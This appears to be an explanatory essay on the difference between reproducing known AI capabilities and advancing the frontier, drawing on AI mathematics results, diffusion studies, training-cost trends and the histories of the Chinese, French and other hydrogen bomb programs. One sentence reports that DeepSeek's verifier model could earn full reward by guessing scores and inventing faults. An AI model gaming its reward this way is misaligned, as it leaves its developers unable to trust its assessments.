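# Catching up to known AI capabilities versus advancing the frontier

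## Reproducing a capability and exceeding one

Building an artificial intelligence (AI) model that does what a competitor's model already does is usually called catching up, and building one that does something no model has done before is called advancing the frontier. The two can differ greatly in cost, in the knowledge they require and in how they affect everyone else, though press reports tend to treat them as the same kind of progress.

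Recent AI mathematics has examples of both. In July 2025 Google DeepMind announced that a version of its Gemini model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reported that the model solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit of 4.5 hours, and that the contest's coordinators graded the answers. At the previous year's contest, DeepMind's systems had solved four problems, but experts translated the problems into a formal language and the computers ran for two to three days. The American company OpenAI reached gold level at about the same time as DeepMind. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model, described in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), that solved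 five of the same six problems.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Most specialists believed that arrangements based on a square grid were close to the best possible, so that the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than $n$. The model found arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for a fixed $\delta$ above zero. DeepSeek knew in 2025 that others had already reached the level it was working toward, but OpenAI had no such assurance, and its model's answer contradicted what most of the field expected. How different are these two tasks, and which should worry people more?

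### The basic terms

A capability is a kind of task that a model can do, such as writing a rigorous proof or finding flaws in software, rather than a score on one test. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) similarly distinguishes performance, which is a metric such as a model's error rate in predicting text, from capabilities, which are the problems a model can solve in the world. Capabilities may appear abruptly even though performance improves smoothly, so a developer cannot always tell from performance metrics what its next model will be able to do.

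Equal scores can also come from unequal conditions. For the hardest problems, DeepSeek's model ran a long search. It kept a pool of candidate proofs, starting with 64, checked each one 64 times, and rewrote the best for up to 16 rounds. Mathematical experts marked the results, not the Olympiad's coordinators, and the problems and DeepMind's solutions had been public for months. Five out of six is therefore weaker evidence for DeepSeek than for DeepMind. Other results partly make up for this, and DeepSeek does seem to have had the capability. Its model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human scored 90. On a set of 60 proof problems built by DeepMind's own team, it beat DeepMind's gold-medal model on the easier half and stayed competitive on the harder half.

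The frontier is the highest level of capability any developer has reached at a given date. The leader is the developer or state that reaches a capability first, and a follower is one that reaches it later. Reproducing a capability means reaching one that someone else has already demonstrated, by the same method or a different one, while advancing the frontier means reaching one that nobody has demonstrated.

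How far a follower is behind the leader can be measured in time or in capability. The lag is the time between the leader's reaching a level and the follower's reaching it, and the capability gap is the difference in their levels on one date. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives both figures for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. On 3 December 2026 the best of these, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index of model ability, against 368 for the best proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2, a capability gap of 31 points. The lag was 64 days, measured from when a proprietary model reached Kimi's score to the release of Kimi's parameters on 4 November. Raschka counts only publicly released models, and laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems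 Are Falling to AI* notes, for example, that the public could not use the unit distance model.

### How developers make a frontier model

Researchers first train many small models to learn which designs, mixtures of text and settings work, and they use the results to predict how a much larger model will turn out. They then carry out the large training run, in which thousands of chips run for weeks or months to adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. This takes a great deal of compute, the computing power that developers use to train, test or run models. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but is not yet very good at following instructions or solving hard problems. Developers teach it those skills by training it further on chosen examples and on tasks with a reward for success.

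Outsiders tend to notice the large training run and overlook the experiments. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities, estimates that compute for the whole project behind GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost about four times as much as compute for the final run.

DeepSeek made its Olympiad model by further training a base model it already had. Its researchers collected 17,503 contest problems that call for proofs, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them as 0, 0.5 or 1. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to list the faults in a proof and match the mathematicians' scores. The verifier could earn full reward by guessing the right score and inventing faults, so the researchers trained another model to check whether the faults were real. Finally, they trained a proof writer, rewarding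 it for proofs that the verifier accepted and for accurate assessments of its own work. In the last two rounds, automatic checking completely replaced human scoring.

A follower that already has a good base model may need only this last stage to reproduce a capability. A newcomer has to go through every stage or obtain someone else's base model.

### Four positions a builder can be in

Suppose that some developer has a capability and another builder does not. The other builder is in one of four positions:

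- It does not know that the capability is possible.
- It knows that the capability is possible, but not how to get it.
- It knows the method, but lacks the means or the skill to carry it out.
- It can obtain the finished model.

According to Rethink Priorities, DeepMind and Google's other AI laboratories had the engineers, data and compute to build a model like GPT-3 before May 2020, but lacked the insight that it would be so useful and that the gains from making language models larger were so predictable. Plenty of their researchers must have suspected that larger models would be better, but they were not convinced enough to spend millions of dollars on one. Seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher. Cottier guesses that without the published papers, it would have taken about six months, and possibly as many as 18, for anyone else to discover either GPT-3's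 capabilities or the regularities behind them.

In the summer of 2025, DeepSeek knew that Olympiad gold was possible but had no published method to follow. OpenAI and Google had not disclosed the design of their models, as the technology news site The Decoder pointed out when DeepSeek published its own. But DeepMind's announcement did mention reinforcement learning (training by reward) on theorem-proving data, a curated collection of good solutions, and a technique for exploring several lines of thought at once. A competent rival can make some use of these hints, so knowing how to reproduce a capability is a matter of degree.

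A model can be hard to reproduce even when its design is public. OpenAI published GPT-3's design and training settings, but the first deliberate attempt to copy it that succeeded, Meta's OPT-175B, came two years later, in May 2022. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had also tried, but its model was clearly weaker. Cottier concluded that access to compute was the main obstacle, followed by expertise. Part of that expertise is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing, such as how to rescue a large training run that is going wrong.

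A builder that can obtain the finished model needs almost none of this. Cottier estimates that once the parameters of OPT-175B and BLOOM, a similar open model, were available, hundreds to thousands of people had the resources and talent to run such a model themselves. Running BLOOM for a day cost about $240 in compute. DeepSeek's Olympiad model is also free to download, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *DeepSeek Pushes Open-Source Math AI to Olympiad Heights*.

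People use "catching up" for all of these situations except not knowing, so the phrase covers a company inventing its own training method, a company raising the money for a method it has read about, and a graduate student downloading a model. A claim that catching up is easy or hard means little unless we know which of these it refers to. The situations also differ in what the builder ends up with. The student can run and modify the model but has not learned how to make a better one, whereas DeepSeek's researchers had a method they could develop further.

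### How capabilities spread

Cottier's study classifies the ways AI technology spreads, a process he calls diffusion. The artifact that spreads can be a trained model, a piece of code, a dataset or an idea about how to train a model. He concentrates on four mechanisms, each starting from more or less a different one of the positions above.

| Mechanism | What happens | Where the builder starts |
|---|---|---|
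| Open publication | The makers release the artifact, or allow its release | It can obtain the finished model, if the model is what they release |
| Replication | A builder trains a new model from scratch on the same design, and it scores within 2% of the original | It knows the method and must find the means and skill |
| Incremental research | A fairly small change to an existing method gives a comparable or better artifact | It knows that the thing is possible, and knows some of the method |
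| Multiple discovery | Two builders reach the same result independently | It does not know that the thing is possible |

The fit is weakest for open publication, because it depends heavily on what the developers publish. Releasing a model gives others the finished system. A paper alone explains how to build something readers already knew was possible, but they still have to find the compute.

Replication in Cottier's strict sense is rare. OPT-175B was the only success he found, and nine GPT-3-like models had already come out of incremental research by then. DeepSeek's Olympiad model also counts as incremental research, since the company reached a known level of capability by its own method. Incremental research can also move from reproducing a capability to exceeding it. Gopher, for example, was a response to GPT-3 and outperformed it.

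Cottier thinks multiple discovery played no significant part in the spread of GPT-3-like models. The Olympiad golds of July 2025 look more like multiple discovery. Two companies reached the same level in the same month, too close together for either to have copied the other's success, though both drew on the same earlier research. Cottier left out leaks and espionage because he saw no sign that they had mattered so far. When they do occur, they give a builder the finished model without its owner's consent.

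### Fission bombs, hydrogen bombs and a moving frontier

A fission bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms such as uranium. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to fuse light atoms, which can release far more energy. People compare AI development with building these bombs because every state that built a fission bomb after 1945 knew that one had worked, while the first builders of the hydrogen bomb were attempting something nobody had shown to be possible.

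The fission bomb and the hydrogen bomb were each an advance for the first state to test one and a reproduction for every state that came later, so it is a mistake to treat only the hydrogen bomb as the advance. In general, a step moves the world's frontier only the first time someone takes it, and anyone who takes it later is reproducing it.

In AI, a capability can go quickly from being at the frontier to being reproduced by others. An Olympiad gold was at the frontier in July 2025. In a test by the software company Cline, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points on the 2026 Olympiad, one above the gold cutoff, for 12 cents. Meanwhile, the frontier had moved to open research problems, where more than one company was making progress. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all announced advances in AI mathematics by September 2026.

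A company that follows on one problem can also lead on another. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Two months later, a mathematician at Anthropic and a colleague at New York University announced a stronger solution, as Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. On the same day, the Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude.

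Once a proof is public, others can build on it immediately without having to reproduce it. For example, Will Sawin of Princeton soon showed that OpenAI's unit distance result holds with $\delta = 0.014$. But a published proof does not give rivals the ability to find such proofs, and a rival that wants that ability still has to build or obtain a model that has it.

### Three consequences that may not go together

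Whether reproducing a capability or exceeding one matters more depends on which danger one is worried about. One is proliferation, the spread of a capability to more developers, states or individuals. Another is misuse, the use of a capability to do harm. A third is the loss of strategic stability, the condition in which rival states see no advantage in attacking each other or in racing ahead regardless of the risk.

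The model that Pilz and colleagues propose shows why the answer could differ among them. A developer invests $i$ dollars in training compute. Hardware turns the dollars into a number of operations, $f_h(i)$, and training methods turn the operations into performance:

$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Chips get cheaper and methods get better, so both functions rise over time. The investment required to reach a fixed performance $p$ therefore falls, which lets more actors reach it. This is called the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance achievable with a fixed investment also rises, which is called the performance effect. The largest investors benefit from this too, so they tend to find new capabilities first even while the old ones spread.

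Proliferation follows the access effect, with the large exception that a released or stolen model lets people skip the cost of training. The risk of misuse depends on whether a model reaches a fixed level of capability. A model good enough to help someone break into a hospital's computers remains dangerous even if a better model exists elsewhere. But the better model can help defenders during the preparation time, the period between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability. Pilz and colleagues think this could work in cybersecurity, where defenders might find the flaws first, but they warn that biotechnology may greatly favor the attacker.

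For rival states, whose AI is more capable may matter more than how capable it is. Where AI systems compete directly, a small lead can bring disproportionately large rewards, and a follower that reproduces every capability a few months late may still lose. But a lead matters less on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and being ahead at that task has been worth very little since.

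## Fission bombs and hydrogen bombs: how long first and later builders took

The usual comparison with AI assumes that building a hydrogen (or thermonuclear) bomb always meant going into the unknown. If so, every state that went from a fission bomb to a hydrogen bomb should have been slow to do it. *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (Billaud and Journé, 2008) gives the dates for the five states that did so between 1952 and 1968. From 1962 to 1966, Pierre Billaud directed the laboratory that designed France's nuclear weapons, so he knows the subject well but also has a reputation to defend. The last column of the table adds the dates that other historians prefer.

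| State | First fission test | First thermonuclear test | Interval | Disputed alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | 1 November 1952 | 7 years 3.5 months | none |
| Soviet Union | 29 August 1949 | 12 August 1953 | 4 years | November 1955: 6 years 3 months |
| Britain | 3 October 1952 | 15 May 1957 | 4 years 7 months | 8 November 1957: 5 years 1 month |
| China | 16 October 1964 | 17 June 1967 | 2 years 8 months | 28 December 1966: 2 years 2 months |
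| France | 13 February 1960 | 24 August 1968 | 8 years 6 months | none |

Every later builder except France went from a fission bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than the United States had, so each was closer behind the United States on the hydrogen bomb than on the fission bomb. Britain's lag, for instance, fell from about seven years to five, and China's from 19 years to 14.

### Which tests count

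The Soviet Union announced its August 1953 test as thermonuclear. Fusion contributed to the explosion, but most of the energy came from fission. The physicist Hans Bethe, who chaired the American committee that analyzed the fallout, did not consider the device a true hydrogen bomb. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) accordingly dates the first Soviet one to 1955. In this usage, a true hydrogen bomb works on the principle that Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found in 1951 at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory.

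Britain deliberately caused some confusion about its progress towards a hydrogen bomb. In May 1957 the government invited reporters to watch a test in the Pacific, and described that year's explosions there as "in the megaton range". Norman Dombey and Eric Grove argued in the London Review of Books in 1992 that this was a bluff, and that Britain first tested a real hydrogen bomb on 28 April 1958. They relied on obituaries, recollections and declassified American papers because Britain's own records were still closed. Historians who have seen more of those records generally date the first full success to 8 November 1957, when Dombey and Grove thought Britain had tested a large fission bomb. On either account, the explosion of 15 May 1957 was well below a megaton.

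Western writers usually date China's first hydrogen bomb to the full-power test of June 1967, but many Chinese nuclear experts date it to a reduced-power test of the principle in December 1966.

Billaud and Journé do not apply one standard throughout. They count a Soviet bomb in which fusion only supplemented fission as a hydrogen bomb. By that standard, China's date would be May 1966, when it tested a bomb of the same general type, and France's would be the autumn of 1966. China is still the fastest and France the slowest under either standard, if it is applied consistently.

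### When the clock starts

A state's first fission test is an arbitrary starting point for timing its work on the hydrogen bomb. American physicists had been thinking about a hydrogen bomb since 1942, but President Truman ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to pursue one only on 31 January 1950, 33 months before the first test. British ministers decided to build one in 1954, a little over three years before the November 1957 test. President de Gaulle demanded a French one on 10 January 1966, 31 months before France had it. China's nuclear ministry set a target date in February 1965, and China tested the principle just under two years later, though a small group had worked on the theory since 1960.

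Measured from a firm political decision, the United States developed the hydrogen bomb about as quickly as Britain and France did, and the fission bomb faster than any other country. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans counts the years from each government's decision to build a bomb to its first successful test: three for the United States, four for the Soviet Union, six each for Britain and France, and nine for China.

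The United States was fighting a world war and had far more money and industry to put into the work than any of the other builders. Because the builders were so unequal, the time each took is a poor measure of difficulty, and it does not show that a fission bomb was easier to invent than to copy.

### What the later builders knew

The early followers on the fission bomb knew much of the method. In a September 1944 letter, Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet program's scientific leader, mentioned about 3,000 pages of new material from spies. After the war, a physicist who joined the secret police's department for atomic espionage found about 10,000 pages in its safes, according to *Notes on Dark Sun*, a set of notes on a history of the hydrogen bomb. Hirsch and Mathews report a common estimate that one of the spies, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos with the British delegation,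 saved the Soviet program one or two years.

Britain had sent scientists to the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program, and several of them later built the British bomb. They already knew what to do, and their main problem, according to Dombey and Grove, was accumulating enough plutonium, which required factories.

Later builders of the hydrogen bomb were in nearly the reverse position. By the time they tried seriously, they had working nuclear industries, and after November 1952 they knew that such a bomb was possible, but they did not know the principle behind it. Spying helped little. Fuchs left Los Alamos in June 1946. In a secret 1952 history, which Hirsch and Mathews obtained in part, Bethe recorded that every important point of the 1946 program had turned out to be wrong. A rival who followed Fuchs's information would have made the same mistakes.

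Bethe's history is also good evidence that the first builder had little assurance of success. The calculations of 1950 went so badly that Bethe thought nearly every scientist would have given up. Teller and Ulam found the solution a few months later, he wrote, "by a series of accidents". Chinese theorists spent the first half of 1965 rejecting one approach after another, and the French were having similar disappointments. But both groups knew that others had succeeded, so they could conclude from a failure that their approach was wrong and look for another.

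Later builders of the hydrogen bomb were therefore reproducing an existing weapon, but they had to rediscover its principle or get it from someone else. Not knowing the principle was mostly what held them back, whereas later builders of fission bombs mostly lacked the means to build one.

### China

China and France pursued the same known goal at about the same time and with the same gap in their knowledge, but they organized the search very differently.

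The Soviet Union agreed in 1957 to give China a model of a fission bomb and the technical data, but it withdrew the offer in June 1959. *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024) recounts that Liu Jie, the minister in charge of the nuclear industry, had meanwhile asked the leader of the Soviet experts how a hydrogen bomb differed from a fission bomb, and got no satisfactory answer. Liu concluded that work on the theory would take a long time and could not wait for a successful fission bomb, but he did not want to distract the institute that was building the fission bomb. So in December 1960 a different institute, the Institute of Atomic Energy, set up its own theory group. The group grew to nearly 40 people, including Yu Min, whom the Chinese now call the father of their hydrogen bomb.

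This group had been working for almost four years when China tested a fission bomb in October 1964. Much of China's record speed comes from counting only the time after that test.

The weapons institute formed a second group in 1963, after finishing the theoretical design of the fission bomb. The group started from a Soviet design, obtained in a way that is still unclear, and decided after about a year that it led nowhere. Zhang's claim that China succeeded without foreign help is slightly too strong, although the Soviet design seems to have slowed the group down overall.

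The theorists also searched every issue of *The New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945, which they borrowed from the Beijing library with special permission. They found one relevant sentence, which attributed the hydrogen bomb to a brilliant but unspecified idea of Edward Teller's.

China's leaders constantly pressed for speed. In November 1964 Liu told Premier Zhou Enlai that a hydrogen bomb would probably take three to five years. Zhou answered that five years was too long, and Mao thought even three was too slow. In January 1965 the ministry merged the two groups, and in February it set 1968 as the date for a test, because that would make China the fastest of the nuclear states. By July every idea the researchers had produced had been rejected, so their leaders decided, as a fallback, to enlarge the kind of bomb they already understood while they kept looking for the real principle.

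In late September 1965 Yu and more than 50 colleagues went to Shanghai to use its computers. They stayed for nearly 100 days, working in shifts around the clock and checking results by hand because the machines were unreliable. Their official task was the fallback, but Yu kept returning to the general problem. A programmer once entered a wrong number and got a spectacular result, and working out why gave the physicists a useful clue. On 5 November Yu presented the principle to the group. Five weeks later, at a planning meeting, the vice-minister Liu Xiyao made it the main line of the program and kept the fallback as insurance. Yu later said this quick decision saved the project from delay by the Cultural Revolution, which began the following May.

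In January 1967 a senior scientist guessed that France might test a hydrogen bomb that year. The Chinese moved their full-power test up from October to July, adopted the slogan "being ahead of France", and carried out the test in June.

### France

The military applications directorate of France's Atomic Energy Commission had grown out of an office of five people in 1954. After the fission test of 1960, its weapons scientists expected to go straight on to the hydrogen bomb. Billaud and Journé list the advantages the French had over the Americans of the late 1940s: they knew that hydrogen bombs worked, they had a rough idea of the size of the American weapons in Europe, and they owned powerful American-made computers.

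But the Defense Ministry controlled the money and refused to spend any on thermonuclear studies. The war in Algeria was expensive, and the armed forces feared that nuclear weapons would reduce the budget for conventional ones. They wanted warheads for aircraft, missiles and submarines soon, and thought that large fission bombs would be enough. De Gaulle did not object. In July 1962, when a minister mentioned 1970 as a possible date for a thermonuclear test, de Gaulle remarked that such things take a lot of time.

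His attitude changed when he realized that China might get there first. In January 1966 he told Alain Peyrefitte, the minister responsible for research and atomic matters, that he wanted a test by 1968 at the latest. The scientists still had no budget for thermonuclear research, and even the prime minister, Georges Pompidou, asked Peyrefitte in private why it mattered. The government repeatedly threatened to dismiss the head of the directorate. He removed Billaud in March 1966 and the director of research the next year, and replaced both with people who were not nuclear physicists.

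In early April 1967 a young engineer named Michel Carayol wrote a short note that contained the principle. He was reserved and did not promote his results, and he had not even marked the note as secret. The head of his branch told Billaud that the idea must work, but then continued with his own designs. Billaud admits that he reacted coolly himself. Nobody told the higher authorities that anything important had happened, and the note went largely unused until September. That month the new director of research, Jean Viard, called some twenty scientists together and scheduled three tests for 1968, two using the branch head's designs and one using Carayol's.

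Two weeks later the French air attaché in London brought a hint from William Cook, who had led Britain's thermonuclear program. The hint was so brief that without Carayol's note the French would have struggled to understand it and might have suspected a trick. With the note, they could tell from the hint which of their own designs was right. Within two days the directorate reorganized its test program around that design, and eleven months later it had a hydrogen bomb.

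Billaud estimates that the hint saved one or two months, since Carayol's design was already on the schedule. That may be too low, because by his own account his colleagues had neglected the idea for five months, and the hint also ended the ministry's harassment.

Once they had the principle, China took 14 months to test it and France almost 17, compared with about 20 for the United States. China and France differed much more in the years before that. China had people looking for the principle from 1960, whereas France had almost nobody free to look until 1966. Chinese leaders were at least as impatient as de Gaulle, but they had supplied staff and backing before they set the deadline. They also had a vice-minister who visited the theorists every week and could recognize the answer when it came.

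Both histories rely heavily on participants' accounts. Zhang draws on Chinese memoirs and commemorative volumes, which tend to be celebratory. Billaud was the first to lose his post, and part of his article disputes another scientist's claim to the credit. Their dates are probably more reliable than their judgments of character.

### What tests gave away

Besides proving that a bomb is possible, a test can give rivals clues to its design. Fallout from an atmospheric explosion drifts across borders, and specialists who collect it can infer something about how the bomb worked. American scientists did this after the first Soviet fission test in 1949 and learned what type of bomb it was. Vannevar Bush, who had headed the panel that reviewed their findings, expected the Soviets to do the same with the first American hydrogen bomb. He urged the secretary of state to postpone the test, and the physicist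 Robert Oppenheimer shared his concern.

Hirsch and Mathews argue that the two men were probably right. Bethe told them that a competent group would need about three years to study the debris and build its own bomb, which matches the time between the American test and the Soviet test of 1955. But a competent group might also need three years to find the principle unaided, so the timing is weak evidence that the Soviets learned from the debris. Hirsch and Mathews concede that they do not know whether Soviet scientists used it, and Soviet weapon designers have since denied that they learned anything from it.

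The evidence for Britain is better, though still secondhand. Bethe said that British colleagues told him in 1960 that they had got the key idea from debris of the 1955 Soviet test, which the Americans had shared with them. Dombey and Grove instead credit John Ward, a theoretical physicist who joined the British weapons laboratory at Aldermaston early in 1955. Ward recalled working out the principle within six months, which would have been before the Soviet test, and returning to the United States because the laboratory's director showed so little interest. Both versions rest on what people remembered decades later. They may both be true, if the British took Ward's idea seriously only after the debris supported it, much as the French took Carayol's note seriously only after Cook's hint.

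France made little use of other states' fallout. Billaud regretted that his country had no proper means of analyzing it, and Bethe thought that the French collected it badly. Bethe could not explain how the Chinese succeeded so quickly. Zhang's account of the theory group, published 34 years later, explains much of their speed.

Britain developed a hydrogen bomb by its own efforts, then armed itself with an American design. American law had forbidden sharing weapon information, but Congress amended it in 1958, after British scientists had shown the Americans a hydrogen bomb design of their own. Britain received blueprints that September, and the first hydrogen bomb to enter service under British control, in 1961, was a version of an American one.

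### Skill that documents do not carry

The Soviet Union had thousands of stolen pages on how to build a fission bomb, but building one was still not simple. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who studied how weapons laboratories work, explain that a builder needs tacit knowledge as well as the explicit knowledge that documents can carry. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols.

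Their main example is Los Alamos. Manhattan Project physicists at first thought that producing the plutonium or enriched uranium would be the hard part, and that turning it into a bomb would be comparatively simple. MacKenzie and Spinardi write in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Teller not to join the laboratory because its task would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

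The example shows that knowing the physics is not enough, but it is less clear that the builders also needed tacit knowledge. The project might have needed several thousand people simply because it involved a great deal of ordinary engineering, all of which they could have written down. The Soviet case has the same weakness as evidence, because Soviet engineers had to build reactors and factories as well as read reports.

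France in 1967 is perhaps a better example. Its weapons directorate had been making and testing fission bombs for years, and that experience enabled its engineers to go from choosing a design principle to a successful test in eleven months. An organization with the same note but no such experience could hardly have done that.

Some of the necessary skill is managerial. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists institutions that can build and run a large construction project among the things a state needs for a bomb, along with materials, scientists and money.

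### Why later programs took longer

Hymans found that later fission programs were slower and less successful than earlier ones, even though more of the science had become public and equipment had become easier to buy. He lists 17 states that made a firm decision to build a bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later succeeded, and they took about 17 years.

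Both averages are correct, but the second is less reliable because it covers only three programs. The seven early programs took 3, 4, 6, 6, 9, 15 and 10 years, a mean of 7.6. Among the later ones, Pakistan took 18 years, South Africa 5 and North Korea 29, a mean of 17.3. South Africa was quicker than five of the seven early builders, so the slowdown among successful programs comes entirely from Pakistan and North Korea. North Korea's figure also depends on treating its 2006 test as a failure and counting to 2009.

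The fall in the success rate is much harder to dismiss. If a program's starting date had nothing to do with its outcome, there would be about a 0.6% chance that all seven early programs would be among the ten successes. Hymans left Iran's case open, and counting it as a success would raise the chance only to 1.7%. He warns that lists of past nuclear programs are unreliable, but says the other available lists have the same trend.

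Hymans attributes the trend to management. He argues that scientists and engineers work well when they control their own work and feel that their professional judgment counts. States with strong, rule-bound bureaucracies tend to let them, while rulers who govern through personal favor interfere, and the work suffers. Most early programs belonged to states with such bureaucracies, and most later ones to states under personal rule. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (Hymans, 2013), he contrasts China, where General Nie Rongzhen protected the experts from politics and got a fission bomb three years ahead of schedule, with Iraq, which spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s and produced no highly enriched uranium.

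He also rules out money as the explanation, because the states that failed had higher average incomes at the start than those that succeeded. He does not give the Non-Proliferation Treaty most of the credit either, since its inspections and export controls were weak until the early 1990s, well after the slowdown became visible. Kincade, who had noticed earlier that proliferation was slowing while knowledge spread, attributed this partly to the efforts of supplier states.

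The French story fits Hymans's theory in one respect. Ministers who knew little physics dismissed the people who did, and Billaud believes that this destroyed the trust people needed to exchange ideas. But the ministers got their bomb by the date they demanded, and the largest delay came earlier, when the government did not want a hydrogen bomb enough to pay for it.

That is close to the main objection to Hymans's explanation, that he never properly weighs management against other explanations. In *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann complains that Hymans drops some of these too early, including how badly a government wants the bomb. The speed of the Manhattan Project is hard to explain without the war. Fuhrmann adds that the Soviet Union and China should both have failed if Hymans were right, yet the Soviet program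 was the second fastest in history.

Gaurav Kampani, another contributor, points out that Saddam Hussein left Iraq's nuclear scientists largely alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they made little progress. Kampani blames a shortage of skilled people and a weak industrial base. He also asks why Iraq's politics would have ruined its nuclear program but not its missile and chemical weapons programs.

Hymans replies that institutions create tendencies, which an exceptional manager such as Nie can overcome. He adds that China's leadership was divided, and that the bomb program did best when the more bureaucratic faction had more power. This is plausible as history, but it makes the theory less useful for prediction, because an outsider would need to know which faction had more power inside a secretive government. The reviewers did accept that bad management was one important cause, and the case studies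 support that.

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, comes close to the opposite view of what states can do. He examines the history of gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, in twenty countries and concludes that even developing countries may now have the technical ability to make nuclear weapons, and that policy has to reduce their desire for them. The two views can be reconciled because Kemp is writing about what a state could do technically, and Hymans about how often the states that tried were able to organize the work.

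The states that tried after 1970 were also mostly poorer or less well organized than the world's most capable industrial countries, many of which already had the bomb by then or had chosen to do without it. Michael Chase, a third contributor to the roundtable, concludes that Japan and South Korea, which have never been the main worry, would probably succeed quickly if they decided to build one. If he is right, the longer times and the failures are better evidence about who was still trying than about whether published knowledge makes a bomb easier to reproduce.

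## Why reproducing a capability costs less than reaching it first

The cost of training an AI model to a given level falls every year. This has made catching up easier in AI than in nuclear weapons, where most states that tried to build a fission bomb after 1970 failed or took longer than their predecessors. A follower in AI saves money in two ways. It starts later, so it can use better chips and training methods, which it would have had even without the leader. It also spends less on failed experiments, because the leader's success shows that the goal is within reach and often reveals something about how to get there.

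Most followers benefit both from coming second and from cheaper chips, which makes the two savings hard to tell apart. A secretive leader can take away much of the first saving but can do little to stop chips from getting cheaper, so the value of secrecy depends on how much of the total saving comes from coming second.

### What a follower gains by waiting

The model that Pilz and colleagues propose covers mainly the gain from coming later. In it, chips turn $i$ dollars into compute and training methods turn the compute into performance, and a single function, $f_c$, can stand for both steps:

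$$p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)$$

Chips and methods both improve, so the performance that any given sum buys goes up from year $t$ to the next:

$$f_c^{\,t+1}(i) > f_c^{\,t}(i)$$

That inequality is the performance effect. The access effect follows from it, as long as spending more always gives a better model. Suppose $i$ dollars were just enough to reach performance $p$ in year $t$. A year later, the same $i$ dollars buy more than $p$, so a developer that wants only $p$ can spend less than $i$. The two effects are the same improvement, measured at a fixed budget and at a fixed performance. In this model, holding back better chips or methods to slow the access effect would also slow the leaders.

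In the simplest model, better chips and better methods each lower the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability, and their effects multiply. For image recognition, Pilz and colleagues report that computing power per dollar doubled about every two years, while better methods halved the compute required every nine months. Together, these would cut the cost about 3.6-fold a year.

The table shows a hypothetical case with rounder numbers. Three developers spend the same amount every year, chips and methods together become ten times as efficient each year, and every tenfold increase in efficiency or spending adds 10 points to a model's score. A particular capability appears at 40 points.

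| Hypothetical developer | Yearly spending | Score at start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | $1 billion | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Smaller company | $100 million | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Research group | $10 million | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| *Cost of reaching 40 points* | | *$10 billion* | *$1 billion* | *$100 million* | *$10 million* |

One more developer gets the capability each year, and by year 3 it costs a hundredth of what the large company paid. Yet the large company stays 10 points ahead of the smaller one throughout. If efficiency grows by a factor $g$ each year and budgets stay fixed, the lag in years is

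$$\text{lag} = \frac{\log(i_{\text{leader}} / i_{\text{follower}})}{\log g}$$

With a tenfold difference in budgets and $g = 10$, the lag is one year. At the image-recognition rate of $g = 3.6$, it would be about 1.8 years.

Nobody in this example learns from anybody else, so the research group gets the capability in year 3 whether or not the large company got it in year 1.

In practice, waiting has lowered training costs by about as much. In 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, on 32 Google chips for a week. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported beating GPT-2's score on a set of 22 evaluations with a model that took three hours and about $73 to train (quoted in Willison 2026). The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

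*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* breaks down an earlier stage of this decline, when Karpathy matched GPT-2 for $672 in 2024. Computation had become about ten times cheaper since 2019. Karpathy also needed about a third as many operations, because he used better text and didn't go through the same text many times. The remaining factor of 2.1 to 2.5, depending on the starting cost, came mostly from keeping the chips busier. Some of these inputs could be wrong by a factor of four, so the split is rough. Still, apart from the model design, which OpenAI had published, little of the saving depended on OpenAI having gone first.

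### Where the simple model breaks down

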